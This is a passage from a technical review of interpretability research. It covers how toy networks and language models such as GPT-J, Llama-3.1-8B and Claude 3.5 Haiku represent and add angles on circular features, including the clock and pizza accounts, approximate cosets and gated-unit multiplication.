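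The third row also raises a problem for the claim that these transformers form vector-addition discs, because by this measure they are slightly closer to the concatenating MLPs than to the adding ones. An appendix concludes that the transformers are far from vector addition, which is hard to reconcile with the main text. This is probably because the adding MLPs lie exactly on the diagonal, so even a small spread makes another distribution look very different from theirs. For example, a phase difference of ten degrees would affect this distance while barely changing the disc.

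### Approximate cosets and the Chinese Remainder Theorem

The account in McCracken and colleagues' paper concerns a different stage, in which clusters of different frequencies combine to single out one answer. It borrows from the Chinese Remainder Theorem, by which, when the modulus is a product of numbers with no common factor, the remainders on division by those numbers determine the residue.

When p = 12 = 3 × 4, the sum 8 + 6 can be found from remainders on division by 3 and 4. Divided by 3, 8 and 6 leave remainders of 2 and 0, so their sum leaves 2. Divided by 4, they leave 0 and 2, so their sum again leaves 2. The residues modulo 12 that leave 2 on division by 3 are 2, 5, 8 and 11, and those that leave 2 on division by 4 are 2, 6 and 10. Each list is a coset, a set of evenly spaced residues. Only 2 is in both, so 8 + 6 is 2 modulo 12.

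Circles can carry out this intersection. At p = 12, the circle of frequency 4 has only three distinct points, each shared by the four residues of one coset. The circle of frequency 3 has four points, each shared by three residues. When the correct answer is 2, its cosine scores on the two circles add up to 2, while the highest-scoring wrong answers, 5 and 11, each total 1. McCracken and colleagues found an exact case in an MLP trained at p = 91 = 7 × 13, where one circle had frequency 35, which gathers the 91 residues into 13 groups of seven.

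A prime modulus has no such groups, so McCracken and colleagues define an approximate coset as a run of neighbours on a circle. At p = 59 and frequency 15, neighbours differ by 4, because 15 × 4 is one more than 59. The run 51, 55, 0, 4, 8 is an approximate coset centred on 0. Each cluster boosts answers in some neighbourhood of its own circle, and since the circles order the residues differently, only the right answer ranks near the top on all of them. McCracken and colleagues call this the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem.

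They also estimate how many frequencies this takes. Suppose that m frequencies are chosen at random and each contributes a cosine of height 1, so that the right answer scores m. The right answer then leads every wrong one by more than Δm, with probability at least ρ, if

m > [2·ln p − 2·ln(2 − 2ρ)] / [ln(π/Δ) − 1].

(Δ is written δ in the paper.) With ρ = 0.5 and Δ = 0.156, this reduces to m > ln p, where ln p is about 4.1 for p = 59, 4.5 for p = 89 or 91, and 4.7 for p = 113. Nanda and colleagues' network at p = 113 has five key frequencies, which is consistent with this bound.

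The match is close partly because of the values chosen for ρ and Δ. Other values would give other numbers, and McCracken and colleagues say it isn't clear which ones suit real networks. The derivation also replaces 1 − cos x with x²/2, which overstates the lead when angles are wide, so it is better read as a heuristic than as a guarantee. The growth rate has stronger support, because the number of learned frequencies followed a logarithmic curve in MLPs with moduli from 3 to 4,999 and in transformers with moduli up to 4,013.

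### How much the coset account explains

According to a theorem in the same paper, first-layer simple neurons switch on only for approximate cosets that contain the right answer. The definition of an approximate coset is so broad that this adds little to the finding that the weights are waves. An approximate coset can be a run of neighbours of any length, up to the entire circle, and every sinusoidal function satisfies the theorem, as noted in its proof. At p = 12, a unit with both phases at 0 is on for at least one input pair for each answer except 6.

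The comparison with the Chinese Remainder Theorem is also loose. The theorem would split 91 into two parts and could not split 89 at all, yet networks learn similar numbers of frequencies for both. Over 100,000 random seeds, MLPs at p = 91 learned all frequencies about equally often, including those that give exact cosets. At p = 66, all the architectures learned the exact-coset frequencies more often than the others. McCracken and colleagues take the first result as a sign that exact and approximate cosets work the same way, and the second as a sign that networks tend towards the exact theorem. Both results also fit the simpler description of the logits as a sum of cosines that peak together only at the right answer.

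One finding from this work removes an apparent third kind of solution. Zhong and colleagues had seen looping, non-circular curves in some embeddings. McCracken and colleagues checked the frequency of each principal component in the p = 91 network. Two components of the same frequency traced a circle, and two of different frequencies traced a looping curve. The looping curves come from plotting one component of one circle against one component of another. Mismatched components can't explain every network that failed the circularity test, because the test scores each component separately.

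The coset account is compatible with clock and pizza being separate circuits. McCracken and colleagues define a network's algorithm as its overall strategy, and they write that "very different pizza or clock circuits" can compute the features it uses. Zhong and colleagues use "algorithm" to mean the steps by which a network adds two angles on one circle. Two networks can therefore share an algorithm in the first sense but not the second. The later claim, about representations, does directly contradict Zhong and colleagues.

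### What excludes the clock

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues remark that the clock cannot occur under the assumptions of their theorem. This is true, but only because the theorem assumes simple neurons. A simple neuron has no product in it by definition, so a layer of simple neurons cannot receive the clock's point. The evidence against the clock is the measured fit of simple neurons to trained networks, which is imperfect.

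An appendix to their paper reports that in transformers with learned attention, some first-layer units combine a simple neuron with a term in a + b at the same frequency. They describe attention as a nonlinearity too weak to supply this term to every unit. *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition* similarly finds both motifs in both architectures, with pizza-like units in the first layer and clock-like terms in later layers and in the logits.

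A weak term can still matter, as the second frequency in Yip and colleagues' units did. Suppose that a unit with phase φ for both residues has the pre-activation

cos(w_k(a − b)/2)·cos(w_k(a + b)/2 − φ) + γ·cos(w_k(a + b) − 2φ),

where γ is the size of the clock term. If this term holds 1% of the variance, γ is about 0.07. Like Yip and colleagues' second frequency, it passes through the linear half of the ReLU without cancelling. Summed over the cluster, it adds (π/2)·γ, or 0.11, to the multiplier of cos(w_k(a + b − c)) at every distance.

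When the residues are as close to opposite as p = 59 allows, the disc adds only 0.018 to the same multiplier, about a sixth of what the clock term adds. So a cluster can have 99% of its variance in the disc's plane and still depend on products for its hardest inputs.

### The best case for two mechanisms

Zhong and colleagues published before this challenge, but one of their measurements is a good answer to it. When they reduced Model B to a single circle, its accuracy did not depend on a − b. If the hidden layer received only the sum of the two points, it would fail on nearly opposite residues. No other circle remains in the embedding to compensate, so Model B's attention must supply something that the sum lacks.

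Attention could supply the clock's products. The formula for a head's output also contains the terms s(a)v(a) + s(b)v(b), where s is the wave in the attention weights and v is the value. If s and v are waves of frequency k, their product at the same residue gives a wave of frequency 2k, so attention could also build a companion circle from the main one. Both the products and the companion circle need attention weights that vary with the residues, so a constant-attention network can't form either.

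On this reading, Model B is mostly a pizza in its first hidden layer but still does something that Model A cannot. Model B's low gradient symmetricity also supports this reading, but gradients measure the effect of small changes to the embeddings, and the changed embeddings don't correspond to any residue. So two networks could have identical pre-activations on all 3,481 real inputs and still have different gradients.

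The argument for equivalence also has a gap in its inference about the logits. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues add up the outputs of a cluster's units, find that the total falls as a and b move apart, and infer that the logits must also depend on a − b. But the network never computes that total. Its output weights have both signs and can cancel the dependence, and Model B's correct logits depend only weakly on the distance between a and b. Their own plots show a cluster's logits as a ring in both kinds of transformer, whereas an uncorrected pizza would give a filled disc.

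Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also propose a very general unifying picture, in which all four architectures compute the same map from the torus to the circle by different routes. In coordinates, the map is the pair of addition formulas for cosine and sine. Any network that places residues on circles and adds them correctly has to compute this map, so sharing it doesn't imply sharing a mechanism. The four architectures are also not all topologically equivalent in their first layers, because the disc and the torus have different Betti numbers. The narrower claim about the two transformers is the substantive one.

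How many networks count as clocks depends on the definition. If a clock must multiply the two inputs before the hidden layer, these experiments suggest that pure clocks are rare or absent among trained transformers. But if the only requirement is that the logits don't depend on a − b, concatenating MLPs come close to being clocks even though they have no attention.

### A measurement that would decide it

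The place to look is the input to the first ReLU layer of a transformer with learned attention. A Fourier transform over a and b together splits each unit's pre-activation into terms with different origins:

| Terms in the pre-activation | Origin |
|---|---|
| Waves in w_k a and in w_k b | the sum of the two points |
| Waves in 2w_k a and in 2w_k b | a companion circle |
| Waves in w_k(a + b) | products formed by attention |

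Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues already calculate this transform, but they use it to find each unit's main frequency. The missing step is to delete the waves in w_k(a + b) from every cluster, leave the rest of the network unchanged, and measure how much higher the right answer scores than the best wrong answer at each value of a − b.

If the lead hardly changes with the distance between the residues, the transformer adds its angles with ReLUs, and the case for a single mechanism holds. But if it collapses for nearly opposite residues, the products contribute something that no constant-attention network can reproduce. Accuracy alone would not settle the question, because circles of other frequencies can keep every answer correct while the lead shrinks. Model B is the natural network to test first, since both groups have analysed it and disagree about how to classify it.

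## Circular features in language models

Some language models, though trained on text rather than tables of sums, also represent days, months and numbers as points on circles. A model can have such a circle without using it, or use it without adding angles on it. There is strong evidence that these circles exist and good evidence that models use them in some tasks, but very little evidence that the models' MLP units combine two circles as the ReLU layers of toy networks do.

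### Weekdays and months

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found circles without choosing the concepts in advance. They used sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite a model's activations (its internal vectors for each word) as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. They grouped directions that pointed in similar ways and plotted the activations using one group at a time. In GPT-2, three groups showed the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century, each in order around a circle. Mistral 7B, a larger model, had circles for days and months.

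They then asked models questions such as what day is two days from Monday:

| Model | Weekday questions correct (of 49) | Month questions correct (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

Guessing would get about 7 and 12 right, so GPT-2 has the circles but can't do the sums.

For the two larger models, Engels and colleagues tested whether the circle affects the answer. They moved the starting day's point to another day's position on the circle and replaced the rest of that word's activation with its average over all the prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as substituting the entire activation from a prompt about the other day. The circle therefore carries most of the information about the starting day that later layers use. But the experiment doesn't show that those layers rotate the circle, because a lookup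 table with seven entries would produce the same result.

### Seven points or a continuous ring

Engels and colleagues also noticed that "very early on Monday" moves the point for Monday slightly towards Sunday, and "very late" moves it towards Tuesday. They took this as evidence that the circle represents time continuously. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, dispute this, mainly using Llama-3.1-8B.

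One experiment moved an activation at layer 2 along a smooth curve through the seven days of the week. The model's output barely changed near each day and changed quickly in between. The same movement at layer 28, close to the output, gave a smoother response, which may explain why earlier experiments at late layers seemed to show a continuous ring.

The model represents the time of day, but not as a position between weekdays on the circle. Adding a clock time to the sentence rotated the day's point by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", rotated it about as far. Moving the point halfway to the next day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it the same distance outside the circle's plane, in the directions that separate early from late times, changed the predicted hour by one to two hours.

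The steps in the output are weaker evidence than the clock-time experiment. Gupta and colleagues found that the logits for the weekday names cause part of the pattern, though a smaller version remains without them. They also point out that weekdays are a discrete concept, so concepts such as colour might behave differently.

All of this is consistent with arithmetic on circles. A toy network with p = 7 also has only seven input points on each circle, and its angles are just as useful for addition.

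### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied ordinary sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J answered 80.5% of them correctly, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama-3.1-8B 98.0%. They modelled the activation for a number a as a weighted sum of a itself and the waves

cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for the periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

Each period gives a circle, and the linear term stretches the circles into a helix. With p = 100, the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 correspond to frequencies 50, 20, 10 and 1. Since 100 is not prime, the circles for the first three periods have fewer than 100 distinct points. The circle of period 10 has one point for each last digit, so 4, 14 and 24 coincide. The circle of period 2 has only two points, one for even numbers and one for odd, so it lies along a single direction.

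A spike in a Fourier spectrum is weak evidence for circular features. It shows that the activations vary with a given period, but the activations for numbers with different remainders may still overlap. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that transformers and linear recurrent networks, which read text through a running memory, learn the same spectrum for numbers but differ in how well simple probes can recover remainders from their activations.

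Kantamneni and Tegmark therefore tested the helix by patching. They ran the model on a sum with the wrong first number, replaced that number's activation with an approximation of the activation for the right one, and measured how far the correct answer's logit rose. For GPT-J, the largest rises at any layer were:

| What they inserted | Rise in the correct logit |
|---|---|
| The complete activation | 8.34 |
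| The fitted helix | 7.21 |
| The circles without the linear term | 6.83 |
| The first nine principal components | 6.13 |
| A polynomial in a with nine terms | 3.09 |

The helix provides 86% of the effect of the complete activation, so the model uses most of what the helix contains for addition. The helix did worse than the principal components on integer division by 5, multiplication by 1.5 and solving x − a = 0, so the activations must contain other information about numbers that the model uses for these tasks.

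### What the fits to GPT-J's units leave open

Further patching traced the sum through GPT-J. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the last position in the prompt. MLPs 14 to 18 produce a helix for a + b, and MLPs 19 to 27 turn it into the logits. Attention does little of the adding. Of the 20 most important heads, 11 mainly move the two inputs, 5 mainly pass on the result, and only 4 could help combine the inputs.

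Kantamneni and Tegmark also looked at individual units. They selected 4,587 units, about 1% of them all, and the model could still answer 80% of the prompts when all other units were held at their average values. They fitted each selected unit's pre-activation with linear terms and waves in a, in b and in a + b. Replacing the real pre-activations with these fits preserved roughly 75% of the performance. The fits relied mostly on the terms in a and b in MLPs 14 to 18, and on those in a + b in later MLPs.

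Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the models use the clock algorithm, but this claims more than their experiments show, because a pizza circuit also takes in waves in a and b and produces waves in a + b. They acknowledge that they could not isolate the step that combines the helices, and they cite the pizza algorithm as a reason to expect many possible solutions. Yip and colleagues identified the same gap in earlier accounts of toy networks.

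GPT-J is a good model for testing whether language models use the mechanism found in toy networks, because each of its MLP units applies one activation function to one weighted sum. For each unit in MLPs 14 to 18 and each period, an experimenter could compare the phase of the unit's output weights on the a + b circle with the sum of its input phases for a and b. The published fits already include the input phases. A match across the units would be direct evidence that GPT-J uses the mechanism.

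### When the addition ignores the circle

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) shows most clearly why it is risky to infer an algorithm from a circle. Llama-3.1-8B represents the months on a circle, and it can answer questions such as what month is six months after August. It could do this by rotating August's point half a turn around the circle, or by adding 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converting 14 to February.

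Rotation on the month circle and ordinary addition can give different intermediate results for questions with the same answer. One month after August and thirteen months after August are both September. Rotation would give the same point for both, while ordinary addition, counting August as month 8, would first give 9 and 21.

Feucht and colleagues found a small set of directions in the middle of the network that carry the result. When they copied the activation along these directions from month questions into unrelated addition prompts, the model tended to output the month question's ordinary sum, such as 9 in one case and 21 in the other. It did so in over 60% of cases, counting outputs that were exactly 100 too high, such as 114 for 14. It never output a month. Copying from addition prompts into questions about months, weekdays and hours also worked, with at least 40% accuracy in each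 task.

Some of the model's mistakes also fit this account. When the model answered a month question wrongly, such as twenty months after October, copying still revealed the correct ordinary sum in 63% of cases. In those cases, the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum to a month. How the model converts 14 to February is still unexplained.

The location of the circles supports the same conclusion. The model combines its two inputs in the MLP of layer 18, at the last position in the prompt. At that position, the circle for the answer doesn't appear reliably until layers 22 to 25. Layer 18 instead has circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal numbers rather than a cycle of 7 or 12. Feucht and colleagues could steer the answers to month questions using circles found from addition prompts alone, but only by making the circles' signals ten times their natural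 size. They acknowledge that these signals may not fully override later computation.

These results are compatible with the experiments by Engels and colleagues, who changed the representation of the starting day at that day's token in early layers. A model can represent the starting day or month on one circle and do the addition on different circles. But the detailed evidence for this comes from one model, and Mistral 7B may work differently.

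### Units that multiply

Unlike the toy networks, Llama's MLPs use gated units, and this difference matters for the mechanism. Each unit computes two weighted sums, g and u, and outputs SiLU(g)·u, where SiLU(x) = x/(1 + e^(−x)) is a smooth function similar to the ReLU. The unit is called gated because g controls how much of u passes through.

Because SiLU(x) − SiLU(−x) = x, two gated units with opposite weights multiply exactly:

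SiLU(g)·u + SiLU(−g)·(−u) = g·u.

For g = 2 and u = 3, the two terms are 5.285 and 0.715, which add to 6. If g is a wave in a and u is a wave in b, the pair produces one of the four products in the addition formulas for cosine and sine. Eight gated units could therefore run the clock algorithm on one circle without a distance factor or products from attention.

SiLU, like ReLU, equals half its input plus an even function, which has the same value at x and −x. In the toy networks, the even part doubles the angle and the linear part, half the input, can only supply a correction. These roles are reversed in a pair of gated units, where the linear part supplies the product and the even parts cancel.

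Feucht and colleagues found 28 units in the layer 18 MLP, about 0.2% of its total, whose outputs point strongly along the directions that encode the sum. Setting these units to zero cut accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%. When they kept these units and set all the others in that MLP to zero, accuracy was 86%.

For questions about months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of the 28 units read one input through g and the other through u. In one of them, g responds when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and u responds when the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 5. Feucht and colleagues suggest that this arrangement lets the model use the multiplication built into its MLP. In the other units, g and u each read both inputs, as they do in all 28 units on plain addition prompts. These units could still compute products, because if g and u are the same sum of two waves,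 g·u is the square of that sum, which contains the same product that Gromov's squared units use.

The units form separate groups, one for each of the periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. A unit's output weights give an arrow in the plane of its period, and its activation sets the length and sign of that arrow. For four hours after 18:00, the arrows within a group should add up to one that points to 22:

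| Period | Angle of 18 | Angle of 4 | Angle of 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 0° | 0° |
| 5 | 216° | 288° | 144° |
| 10 | 288° | 144° | 72° |
| 20 | 324° | 72° | 36° |

Feucht and colleagues plotted the arrows for this prompt at these four periods, and the totals pointed to the answer. No single unit performs the rotation, just as no single ReLU does in the toy networks. The short periods help distinguish the answer from its neighbours. When Feucht and colleagues removed only the two units of period 2, some of the probability moved to neighbouring answers of the wrong parity.

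The toy account therefore correctly predicted the groups of units and their combined output. But the units' patterns, and the multiplication built into gated units, suggest that Llama has an easier way to compute the sum than doubling an angle with absolute values. The pizza circuit is more plausible as a model of networks without gated MLPs.

### Rotating a curve by a fixed amount

Attention can also compare positions on curves. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) studies how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku places line breaks in fixed-width text. The model has to track how many characters the current line contains and compare that number with the line width.

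The language model that Gurnee and colleagues studied represents the number of characters in the current line, from 1 to 150, along a twisting curve. Six dimensions capture 95% of the variance in the average activations for the different counts. When the researchers replaced the activation's component in this six-dimensional space with the one for another count, the model changed its prediction of where the line would end.

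Line widths lie on a similar curve. Some attention heads rotate one curve so that it lines up with the other at a particular offset, and the attention score is then high when a certain number of characters remain. The calculation is simplest for a single circle. If i is the current count, j is the line width and δ is the fixed rotation, the score is

cos(w(j − i) − δ),

where w is the angle between successive counts. It is largest when w(j − i) equals δ. Several heads with different offsets together give a precise estimate of the space left.

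The rotation in the line-breaking heads is much easier than the one in modular addition. It is fixed, and therefore linear, so a weight matrix can carry it out. The attention score is then the dot product of two activations, which is also how the clock algorithm compares its computed point with each candidate answer. Modular addition needs a rotation by an angle that varies with the input, and the result has to be a new point, not just a score. The line-breaking heads therefore show that language models can use curved features, but they are not evidence for angle doubling in MLPs.

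Gurnee and colleagues found that many attention heads together produce the curve. Each contributes part of the curvature, because no single head's output varies enough to create the whole shape.

### Searching for directions when the feature is a plane

A method that looks for one direction at a time can predict a curved feature's value accurately and still misdescribe its shape. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a linear probe, which reads along one direction, predicts the character count with an R² of 0.985, even though the curve representing the count needs about six dimensions.

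A single direction captures only part of the weekday circle. If the seven days are evenly spaced and a probe reads along the direction of Monday, Tuesday and Sunday both score 0.62, so its output doesn't distinguish them. Deleting that direction collapses the circle onto the perpendicular line, but the weekday can still be recovered because all seven days have different positions there, with Monday at 0, Tuesday at 0.78 and Sunday at −0.78. An experimenter who saw no change in the model's behaviour after the deletion might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the circle.

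Sparse autoencoders split circles for a related reason. They combine directions using only non-negative weights, so they need at least three directions to reach every point on a circle around the origin. They are also trained to keep few directions active at once, which favours more directions that each cover a short arc. For Claude's character counts, Gurnee and colleagues found ten such features, each active over a limited range, with two or three active at a time. They call the extra work of interpreting these pieces a "complexity tax". T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* found similar hill-shaped responses in openly available models and reported that automatic labels often miss what the features do in counting.

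*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel et al., 2026) tested five types of sparse autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. None represented curved features with a small set of directions that stayed active over the whole curve. The autoencoders needed many more directions than the curve has dimensions, and those directions overlapped. When the feature was the calendar year, some directions responded to the last digit and others to the decade.

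The pieces are also hard to regroup. Engels and colleagues grouped directions that point in similar ways, but two pieces of the same circle can be at right angles or even opposite. Bhalla and colleagues took three features each for colours, days and temperature and compared several ways of regrouping them. Similarity of direction failed to separate the three concepts, while measures of which features are active together, or exclude one another, worked best. This test was small, and grouping by direction did find the weekday circle in GPT-2, but it may have missed others. Engels and colleagues suggested weak clustering as one possible reason why they found so few interpretable multi-dimensional features.

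### From toy networks to large models

Reuse is one part of the toy account that does seem to carry over to language models. Exoo and colleagues' small transformer used the same MLP to add numbers modulo 59 whether a prompt gave them directly or through variables. During training, they withheld about 30% of the number pairs in every form and kept certain variables out of certain positions. The trained network correctly answered 99.4% of sums with withheld pairs and 99.6% of sums with variables in new positions. It learned to add plain numbers first. The attention patterns that fetch the values of variables emerged later, with a sharp improvement between steps 5,300 and 5,400. Exoo and colleagues analysed one training run in detail. Similarly, in Llama, a much larger model, the same 28 units add numbers, months, weekdays and hours.

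The other simplifications of the toy networks are harder to apply to language models. The toy networks are trained on every residue equally often and have nothing else to learn, and the calculation usually fits in one hidden layer. In GPT-J, moving the inputs, adding them and reading out the answer takes about twenty layers. The numbers in ordinary text are also unevenly distributed, and models may store them in several ways at once, as the division and multiplication results suggest.

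The most important difference from toy models may be that language models share units among features. A toy unit is typically used for only one circle. The groups in Llama look similar, but Feucht and colleagues identified them on arithmetic prompts, and the same units may respond to unrelated features in other text. In an ordinary ReLU unit, another active feature would act as a bias that changes from prompt to prompt. If this bias is larger than the amplitude of the unit's wave, the unit stays on or off at every angle and doesn't help double the angle. An MLP that shares its units among many features can double angles only if the other features are mostly inactive during arithmetic, or if their effects cancel across the group.
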